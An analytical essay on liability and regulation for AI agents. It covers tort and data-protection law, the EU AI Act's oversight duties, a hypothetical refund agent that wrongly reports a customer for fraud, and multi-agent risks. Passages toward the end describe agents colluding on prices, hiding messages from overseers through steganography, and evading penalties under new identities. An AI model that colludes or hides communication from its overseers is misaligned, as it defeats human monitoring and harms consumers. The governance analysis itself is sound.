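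This argument is strong against punishing the software but weak against punishing the company, because a fine on the retailer still reaches managers who can remove a tool or lower a limit. Kolt therefore wants to place liability on the people and companies that design, supply and use agents. In dividing it among them, Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Dividing it by how much control each had would be a mistake, because a company could then reduce its liability by supervising its agents less.

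Kolt's scheme leaves two difficulties. Agency law makes a principal liable for careless selection, training or supervision only if the harm was foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict. The law also expects more care from specialists. If courts held medical agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones, the richest developers might leave medical agents to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

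### The case that existing law copes

Data protection law can treat an agent as simply a tool. The ICO's view is that organisations stay responsible whatever their agents do. It adds that people must be told about important automated decisions and be able to contest them and ask for a person to step in. It also expects suppliers to make sure an agent suits the customer who buys it, since ordinary users can't be expected to build their own safeguards.

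Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone sued over harm from AI that they developed, modified or used cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the measure, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, and they can present evidence of comparative fault to argue that others share the blame.

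The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts with government support, concluded that England and Wales need no special law for most cases. It consulted on a draft legal statement in January 2026 and published the final version in July. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement covers only unintended harm and does not bind the courts. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are hard to predict, its reasoning is opaque and its user has limited control. The taskforce therefore reached its conclusion with Matthias's kind of machine in mind.

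Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version keeps the draft's main position that contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) will govern most disputes. The final version also covers non-delegable duties more fully. These are duties an organisation still owes after handing the work to someone else. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that a business can't escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it. Professionals may be negligent if they use AI badly, or if they fail to use it when a competent colleague would have. But developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they couldn't foresee.

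The European Union has gone further for certain kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they may also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

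These rules directly address the responsibility gap, since a victim can win without showing that the maker could have predicted what the software would do. However, they cover only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The directive doesn't compensate a person who loses only money, or a company whose business database an agent deletes. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes different regulatory philosophies in Britain and the EU. For a victim, the main difference would be what they have to prove.

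### What regulators assume a company knows and controls

The case against existing law is stronger when it comes to preventing harm through regulation than compensating people afterwards. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulation assumes a company can predict the risks of its activities, control them and explain what went wrong, and that agents weaken all three assumptions. The researchers, who are at Queen Mary University of London and received funding from Microsoft, examined the EU's AI Act and the rules for online platforms, data protection and British financial services.

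The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must meet standards such as accuracy and fairness, and must be able to show that it has met them. Reed and colleagues argue that a controller can't avoid these duties by saying that the agent acted independently, because choosing an agent that will work out for itself how to use the data is a decision about how to use the data.

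They find that regulators took the same view in three disputes. In March 2023 the Italian authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data. Authorities in France, Britain, Italy and Greece held Clearview AI responsible for software that collected more than three billion images of faces from the web. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model, but the Dutch regulator rejected this defence.

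None of these systems was an agent in the sense used here, and some of the cases are closer precedents than others. The Italian order was largely about the failure to inform users, the legal basis for training and the lack of age checks. Clearview's software did what the company had built it to do. The Dutch case is the best precedent, because an organisation used its ignorance of the system as a defence and lost.

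In practice the duty is less strict than it looks. Regulators publish guidance, and a company that follows it can usually expect a milder response when something goes wrong. Regulators also judge a company largely by whether it assessed the risks, installed safeguards, watched for failures and corrected them. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than a guarantee.

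To assess the risks of its refund agent, the retailer needs to know how the model fails and how a supplier changed it. The developer may have found some of these failures in testing, but it and the supplier may keep what they know confidential, and some faults appear only when their work is combined. Reed and colleagues think that a policy of reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards can't be enough under data protection law, and that the controller has to put technical limits on what the agent can do with personal data. The retailer can do this without understanding the model, for instance by giving the agent access to orders but not to customers' messages.

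Good monitoring can also count against the company that does it. If a retailer discovers that its agent is treating some customers unfairly, there is now a record that it knew, and several regulators may take an interest in that record at once. The retailer could more plausibly claim ignorance if it had never looked. Reed and colleagues warn that companies will prefer not to know about a harm if they would learn of it too late to prevent it, but early enough for that knowledge to be used to prove they were responsible.

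Reed and colleagues would keep existing regulation, whose basic tools they consider still suitable, but they want it to cover suppliers. They also want more information to pass along the supply chain and supervision to happen while agents run. British financial regulators already require banks to obtain certain promises from the companies that run their IT, which led suppliers to offer contracts written for banks. For standards that depend on judgement, such as reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should do at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Other professionals could then assess the agent's work, as doctors assess other doctors' work.

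### An AI Act written for finished products

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, was the first comprehensive law on AI. Lawmakers drafted it before agents were in wide use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that it formally covers agents but is poorly suited to them. Kolt also wrote *Governing AI Agents*, so the two papers' agreement is not independent support.

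Much of the Act resembles product safety law. A supplier states what its system is for, tests it against requirements and puts it on the market. The most demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for certain decisions in education or justice. This works for a program that does one job, but an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives later. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, so a test at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to how it behaved there.

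The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 close part of this gap. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses remain feasible and foreseeable. An agent offered only for handling refunds would probably still fall outside the high-risk rules, however much money it controlled.

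The Act also relies on companies to pass information along the supply chain. The supplier of an agent needs to know the model's weaknesses, while the model's developer can't anticipate every tool the agent will use. A recent amendment helps when a customer repurposes a system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants with a general office agent. The customer takes on the supplier's duties. The original supplier must share its documentation and known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out such uses. Companies that make only the tools, such as a connection to a payment service, fall outside the Act's main categories, so their cooperation depends largely on contracts.

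Regulators see most of this information before a system goes on sale or in periodic reports. They can inspect premises, demand corrections, order a system off the market and impose fines, but they first have to notice a problem. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025, while METR, a research organisation that mainly studies the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, had 30. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to see continuously how agents behave in use. They also note that the Act gives people no right to sue under it, so victims have to rely on other laws.

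### The duty of human oversight and its delay

Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may pose a risk.

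Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles. The supplier must either build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation using the system, but that organisation has no clear duty to carry them out. It must follow the supplier's instructions for use, though it is unclear whether this general duty covers a complex system of human review. Reed and colleagues read Article 26 as somewhat stricter, because they include competent human oversight among its concrete duties and consider the duty to suspend absolute.

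Even with strict enforcement, Article 14 would be hard to apply to agents, because it depends on people being able to follow what a system is doing and halt it safely. An official can do this with software that recommends whether to admit a student, because the recommendation has no effect until the official acts on it. If an agent sent the rejection itself, the official would have only seconds to understand what it was doing and stop it, unless the supplier made it hold each decision for approval.

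No organisation has to comply with either duty yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council adopted a delay that June. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as those in education and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards suppliers need in order to comply were late. The European standards bodies drafting them now also have time to take agents into account. Because the rules do not apply yet, the criticism from Gardhouse and colleagues is an interpretation of the text that cannot be tested against an enforcement record.

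### One false fraud report

In a hypothetical case, a retailer in England buys a ready-made refund agent from a software firm, which built it on an AI company's model. The AI company is the developer, the software firm is the deployer and the retailer is the user. The retailer tells the agent to cut losses from false claims. A customer then reports a broken kettle, her third honest claim that year. The agent refuses the refund and prepares a report to a fraud register that lenders consult, using a reporting tool that the software firm had switched on by default. A clerk approves the report, one of 240 decisions that day. A lender sees the entry and withdraws the customer's loan, and she loses a £900 deposit on a flat.

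The customer's claim for the £40 kettle is simple because the retailer sold it and owes her a remedy for faulty goods even if no one was careless. To recover the £900, she can use Article 82 of the UK GDPR, which gives people compensation when a breach of data protection law harms them. She has to show that the report broke that law, for instance because it was false, and that it cost her the deposit. The retailer avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible, but it chose the agent and gave it the goal.

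| Party | Why it might be liable | What makes fault hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI company (developer) | Its model tends to mistake repeated claims for fraud | It may not have foreseen this use, and the others changed how the model worked |
| Software firm (deployer) | It switched on the reporting tool by default | The retailer could have switched the tool off |
| Retailer (user) | It used the agent to make decisions about its customers | The customer need not prove carelessness |

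The customer has no contract with the other two companies and would struggle to win a claim against either. The software firm probably handles her data on the retailer's behalf, and data protection law makes such a firm liable only if it breaks its own specific duties or departs from the retailer's instructions. She could sue for negligence, but English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss between strangers. If she lived in Germany, the EU's new product liability rules would not help her, because she suffered no injury or property damage.

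So the customer can probably recover her money, and the harder dispute is over who bears the cost in the end. The retailer may sue the software firm under their contract, if the contract doesn't limit the firm's liability to a small sum. The firm will say that the retailer set a careless goal. The AI company will say that it warned about false accusations in its documentation, and the firm may reply that the warning concerned credit applications. A full log could show what the agent read and did, although current methods often miss the decisive step even with full records. The log would not show whether leaving the tool on was careless, which depends on what a reasonable software firm would have done. There is little established practice for comparison.

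A California court would not let any of the three companies argue that the agent acted autonomously, but each could still dispute causation and foreseeability. The clerk is unlikely to have to pay damages, since employers generally answer for their staff's mistakes at work. But the retailer might discipline the clerk and leave the reporting tool switched on, which would be the misplaced blame Elish described.

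Difficulty of proof also affects how much companies spend on prevention:

expected liability = total harm × chance that someone proves fault

Suppose the model's tendency leads to false reports about 1,000 customers, each of whom loses £900. The AI company could have prevented this £900,000 of harm for £300,000. If others can prove its fault in only one case in five, it expects to pay £180,000, so leaving the model alone is cheaper. If they can prove it in half the cases, it expects to pay £450,000 and saves money by fixing the model.

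Courts can raise that chance without knowing more about how models work. They can order companies to disclose their records, or presume fault when a company should have kept records and did not. Presuming fault would also counter a problem that worries Reed and colleagues, that companies may prefer not to know, because a company that never looked would be worse off than one that did.

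## Do the three effects together produce a problem of a new kind?

Speed, thin review and poor tracing each leave some older remedies in place. If the clerks miss a wrongful refusal, the retailer can still trace it and repair the agent, and if tracing fails, the retailer can still pay the customer. But these remedies often back one another up, and a problem counts as new once all of them fail. Effects that a company can manage one at a time might therefore create a new problem when combined.

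### How the effects feed one another

Suppose the retailer's agents decide 1,000 claims a day and get 1% of them wrong. Clerks review the decisions but miss a fifth of the mistakes, and the retailer needs five days to find and repair the fault that causes them.

mistakes before repair = claims a day × share wrong × share missed × days to repair

In this case, ten mistakes reach customers. The retailer then speeds the agents up to 5,000 claims a day. The clerks can't review most of the decisions, and the share of mistakes missed rises from 20% to 80%. Each approval had also recorded who decided and when, and without those records the repair takes 15 days. Now 600 mistakes reach customers, 60 times as many, because volume rose fivefold, the share missed fourfold and the repair time threefold.

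The evidence for these links is uneven. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as output grew. The link from review to records is weaker, because a company can log decisions that no person approves. At Knight Capital, poor tracing delayed the repair, and the faulty system kept trading while staff searched for the cause. But Knight's system contained no AI agents. Nobody seems to have measured all three links in one organisation.

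Poor tracing can also hide the harm caused by removing a checkpoint. If the retailer never learns which mistakes a clerk would have stopped, its managers see only the wages they saved and have no reason to bring the clerk back.

Because the effects multiply, the retailer can also cut its mistakes sharply by reversing them. Restoring the old quality of review would cut the 600 mistakes to 150, and restoring the five-day repair as well would cut them to 50. For a company that controls its own agents, the three effects together therefore intensify an existing problem. The blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh came closer to a case where every safeguard fails. It did its harm as soon as it was published, possibly nobody reviewed it first, and Shambaugh couldn't identify the operator. Even so, the post's host could have taken it down, just as it could take down an anonymous attack written by a person.

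### What can go wrong between agents

Other failures arise only when agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts them into miscoordination (agents fail to work together), conflict (their goals clash) and collusion (they cooperate in ways that harm others). It also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including unequal information and weak security between agents.

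Some of these failures have familiar remedies. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues cite, groups of language models sharing a fishery or pasture usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. People have long overused shared resources in the same way, and have learned to prevent it with quotas, monitoring and penalties that increase with each offence.

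But Reid and colleagues say four features of agents break with human experience. Failures can spread faster than people can step in, one flaw can appear in every copy of an agent, agents have short-lived identities and don't fear punishment, and their messages may become unreadable to people.

### Cascades that outrun people

In a team of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread through all the agents linked in this way. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's work on a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

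Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested whether agents in large populations follow one another. They adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, and ran it with 168,480 agents built on 13 models. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and under the stronger form of influence the most popular songs also came first. For each model and each form of influence, the researchers ran eight separate populations of 720 agents.

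Agents that saw the counts herded. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. To measure how far a population strayed from independent choices, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in the influenced population, q is its share among independent agents, and the sum is over all songs. On average, D was about nine times its value in the human experiment under weak influence, and four times under strong influence. These multiples overstate the difference in behaviour. If independent agents split evenly between two songs, a 60–40 split among influenced agents gives a D of 0.02, and an 80–20 split gives 0.19, more than nine times as much.

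The comparison with people is also loose, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. The human participants could listen to the songs and download them, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 strayed about as far as people did under strong influence, so the newest models may do better still. The more worrying result is that the agents were less able than people to drift back towards good choices after a cascade, so someone may need to intervene more often.

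The closest older problem is contagion in markets. Depositors join a bank run because they see others withdrawing their money. Reid and colleagues imagine shoppers' agents that all switch to the cheapest insurer, which raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next one. They think the new element is that such fast loops could spread beyond high-frequency trading. They suggest old remedies, such as automatic pauses and a compulsory delay before each transaction.

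The song experiment points to another old remedy, which is to hide what others are doing. Agents that could not see the counts produced nearly the same popularity shares each time. Sealed bids similarly stop bidders from reacting to one another. A platform can hide such information in advance, so nobody has to act faster than the cascade.

### One flaw in every copy

A company that hires a thousand clerks gets a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, but a thousand copies of one agent share the same weaknesses. This undermines voting, a common way to catch mistakes. Suppose three agents vote on each claim and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

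3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three agents make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, so the retailer has paid for three agents that together are no more reliable than one.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

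Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that checks on a single model cannot predict what happens once it is in use everywhere. If one or two models become dominant, a subtle flaw in them becomes common too. Their argument is about where testing has to take place, and they do not measure how much harm shared flaws have caused.

Ordinary software has the same problem. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Engineers limit such failures by sending an update to a few machines first and keeping the previous version ready. The retailer can try a new agent on 1% of claims before using it on the rest.

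A single repair can reach every copy, which is an advantage over clerks. The retailer may have to wait for the model's developer to make the repair, and the trial could miss a flaw that appears only in rare cases. But staged releases and rollbacks still reduce the harm, so this is an existing problem made worse.

### Agents that can start again under a new name

Punishment deters people partly because they can't easily become someone else. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it at almost no cost. If a marketplace bans "Model A", its developer can return with "Model A.1". The penalty that counts is therefore:

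effective penalty = the smaller of the penalty and the cost of a new identity

A ban that would cost a seller $10,000 in lost sales deters very little if a new account costs $5.

Penalties can still change what software does if its designers build them into its training. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with pricing programs that learned by trial and error and were much simpler than language models. With no penalty, the programs reliably learned to keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers added a penalty for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. This worked because the same programs kept learning and the researchers controlled how they learned. A marketplace usually doesn't control how a seller's agent learns.

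Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how easily one person can create many identities. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. A reputation system that counted each agent as an independent customer would be easy to manipulate, though these figures don't show that anyone used the extra identities to escape a penalty.

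Shell companies have long served the same purpose. A director can close a company that owes money and open another, so courts sometimes punish the director as well. In an Australian price-fixing case that Idowu and colleagues describe, the court fined two waste companies and banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years.

That remedy works for agents too, if somebody can identify the principal. On the open internet this is often impossible because no organisation has the standing to issue identities to all agents, as Reid and colleagues note. They compare the gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates for secure connections. Until someone does the same for agents, a marketplace can demand a large deposit from unknown sellers. This directly raises the cost of a new identity, but also keeps out honest sellers who can't afford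 the deposit.

### Messages people can't read

Agents mostly exchange messages in ordinary language because their models learned from human writing. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift towards a more efficient shorthand, or hide messages inside innocent-looking text, a technique called steganography. The evidence is still early. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Buscemi and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-4o agents played repeated games and developed the kind of signals that hidden collusion would need, though this is not yet secret coordination. Motwani and colleagues, cited by Idowu and colleagues, show that agents can pass secrets in natural language without an overseer detecting them.

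The best field evidence of algorithms keeping prices high comes from German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, according to Reid and colleagues, who cite research by Assad and colleagues. Hammond and colleagues also use this market as a case study. The algorithms were not language models and had no way to communicate with one another, but each could learn from its rivals' prices that undercutting them was unprofitable. This was already a legal problem before algorithms, because competition law generally forbids agreements on prices but not independent decisions to match a rival's price.

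Companies have also colluded through coded signals. In an American auction of radio licences in 1996 and 1997, the telephone company US West wanted its rival McLeod to stop bidding for licence number 378. US West placed bids ending in 378 on other licences that McLeod wanted, and McLeod stopped bidding for licence 378. The regulator later made bidders choose from preset amounts so that they could not hide messages in the digits. In another case that Idowu and colleagues describe, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises that they had not committed to.

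Both remedies limit what a message can carry and don't require anyone to decode it, so they also apply to agents. The retailer can require its agents to exchange forms with fixed fields rather than free text. It can also have software reword their messages before delivery, which Reid and colleagues say blocks many but not all hidden signals.

One old remedy, offering leniency to cartel members who confess, does fail if agents learn to collude without anyone at their companies knowing. Many cartels end through such confessions. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. If no person knows about the collusion, no one can confess, and if the agents' messages are unreadable, investigators can't rely on documents either. Competition authorities would have to depend on statistical tests for suspicious prices, which they already use against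 human cartels. By the test of old remedies, this is still an intensified problem, but the authorities would have fewer ways to deal with it. It would be closer to a new problem if the harm left no statistical pattern to detect, for instance if two agents secretly passed customers' data to each other.

### A theorem about who can be responsible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make the strongest case that something has changed. They argue that in some groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility for an outcome can meet four conditions:

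- **Attributability:** only those who helped cause the outcome bear any responsibility.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member bears more than a negligible share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups in which people and agents influence one another in a loop. In the paper's hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, who sends updates back to the diagnostic model. Each model's autonomy score, between 0 and 1, is the product of how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how independently of the supervisor it forms its beliefs. The diagnostic model scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the treatment model scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175.

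Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop and n the number of members, counting both people and models. The proof then has three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, only they can bear responsibility for these outcomes.
2. The more autonomous the models are, the less anyone in the loop can predict. The paper puts each member's foresight at no more than 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ).
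3. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible if n(1 − Λ) is less than 1. This happens when:

Λ > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. The paper also applies the formula to a financial trading system, first as described and then with more autonomous agents:

| System | Lowest autonomy score (Λ) | Threshold | Most responsibility the loop can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
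| Hospital | 0.175 | 0.667 | 2.475 |
| Trading | 0.621 | 0.667 | 1.137 |
| Trading with more autonomy | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.900 |

Only the last system crosses the threshold, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody able to bear it. Tibebu and Shemtaga chose these scores for illustration rather than measuring them in real systems. They also ran the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and they present this as a check of the model's consistency, not as evidence about the world.

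The paper opens with a system that reallocates ventilators against the physicians' rules. It finds no satisfactory answer to who is accountable when a patient dies. Surprisingly, the hospital system in the worked example falls far below the threshold, so all four conditions can hold. The model that allocates resources is not part of the loop with the physician, so the calculation leaves out its autonomy.

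The conditions can hold only because the models can be assigned some of the responsibility. The physician's share can't exceed 0.825, so at least 0.175 must go to software that can't compensate anyone. The calculation leaves out the hospital as an organisation, which a patient's family would probably sue.

### Do institutions need these conditions?

The foreseeability condition fails for ordinary accidents. Suppose a driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist. Given what each of them knew, the chance of a crash on that trip was perhaps one in 10,000, so neither one's share of responsibility can exceed 0.0001. Their shares then add up to at most 0.0002, but completeness requires them to add up to 1. No division of responsibility for the crash can meet both conditions, even though no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold by assuming that the foresight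 of everyone who contributed adds up to at least 1, which is untrue of rare accidents.

Courts use foreseeability differently. They ask whether a reasonable person would have guarded against that kind of harm. If so, they may hold the driver liable for all the harm that resulted.

The second step of the proof also has a gap when an outcome is likely, because someone can be unsure what an agent will do and still predict the result. Suppose 95% of patients recover whichever treatment a model chooses. The physician can then expect recovery with 95% confidence, however unpredictable the model is, but with a Λ of 0.7 the paper would limit that foresight to 30%.

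Completeness is closer to what institutions want, since victims need someone to pay for the whole loss. But the law can achieve this without first dividing responsibility into shares that add up to 1. Under joint and several liability, a court can order any one of several wrongdoers to pay the full amount and leave them to divide it among themselves. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for the shared accountability they recommend above the threshold. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if the requirement to have caused the outcome applies to the group as a whole rather than to each member.

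The theorem is therefore weak evidence of a new governance problem. It quantifies the older worry about a responsibility gap, but institutions already compensate victims without meeting the theorem's conditions. Its attention to feedback loops is more useful. An agent that adapts to its reviewers is harder to predict than one that only sends them work, so a company could keep an agent from learning from reviewers' reactions while a case is still open.

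### How common are connected agents?

Cascades and collusion require agents that interact, and companies rarely connected agents on purpose in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues found that coding tools were the main exception, because they start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Some customer service systems pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole conversation, so misunderstandings have few chances to spread. These findings come from consultations with a selection of companies, so they can't establish how common connected agents are across the economy.

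Large numbers of agents have nevertheless influenced one another without anyone planning it, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki. Those agents wrote in ordinary language that outsiders could read, and they were part of OpenAI's own work on its models, so one company could stop them all once it knew what was happening.

Agents also increasingly depend on software that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on servers that offer tools to agents. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A flaw in a popular tool could affect agents at many otherwise unconnected companies.

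Consumers may bring agents together sooner than companies do. A retailer that built its refund agent for human customers is running part of a multi-agent system as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. Meta's Muse already shops for its users. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases.

Usually only one side in a business negotiation has an agent so far. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, who are still represented by people. None of these examples shows how often agents deal with each other, and a company can't easily count those cases when many agents look like ordinary visitors. If thousands of customers' agents began to behave badly at once, the retailer could not switch them off. It could stop issuing refunds, which would protect its money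 but also delay payments to honest customers.
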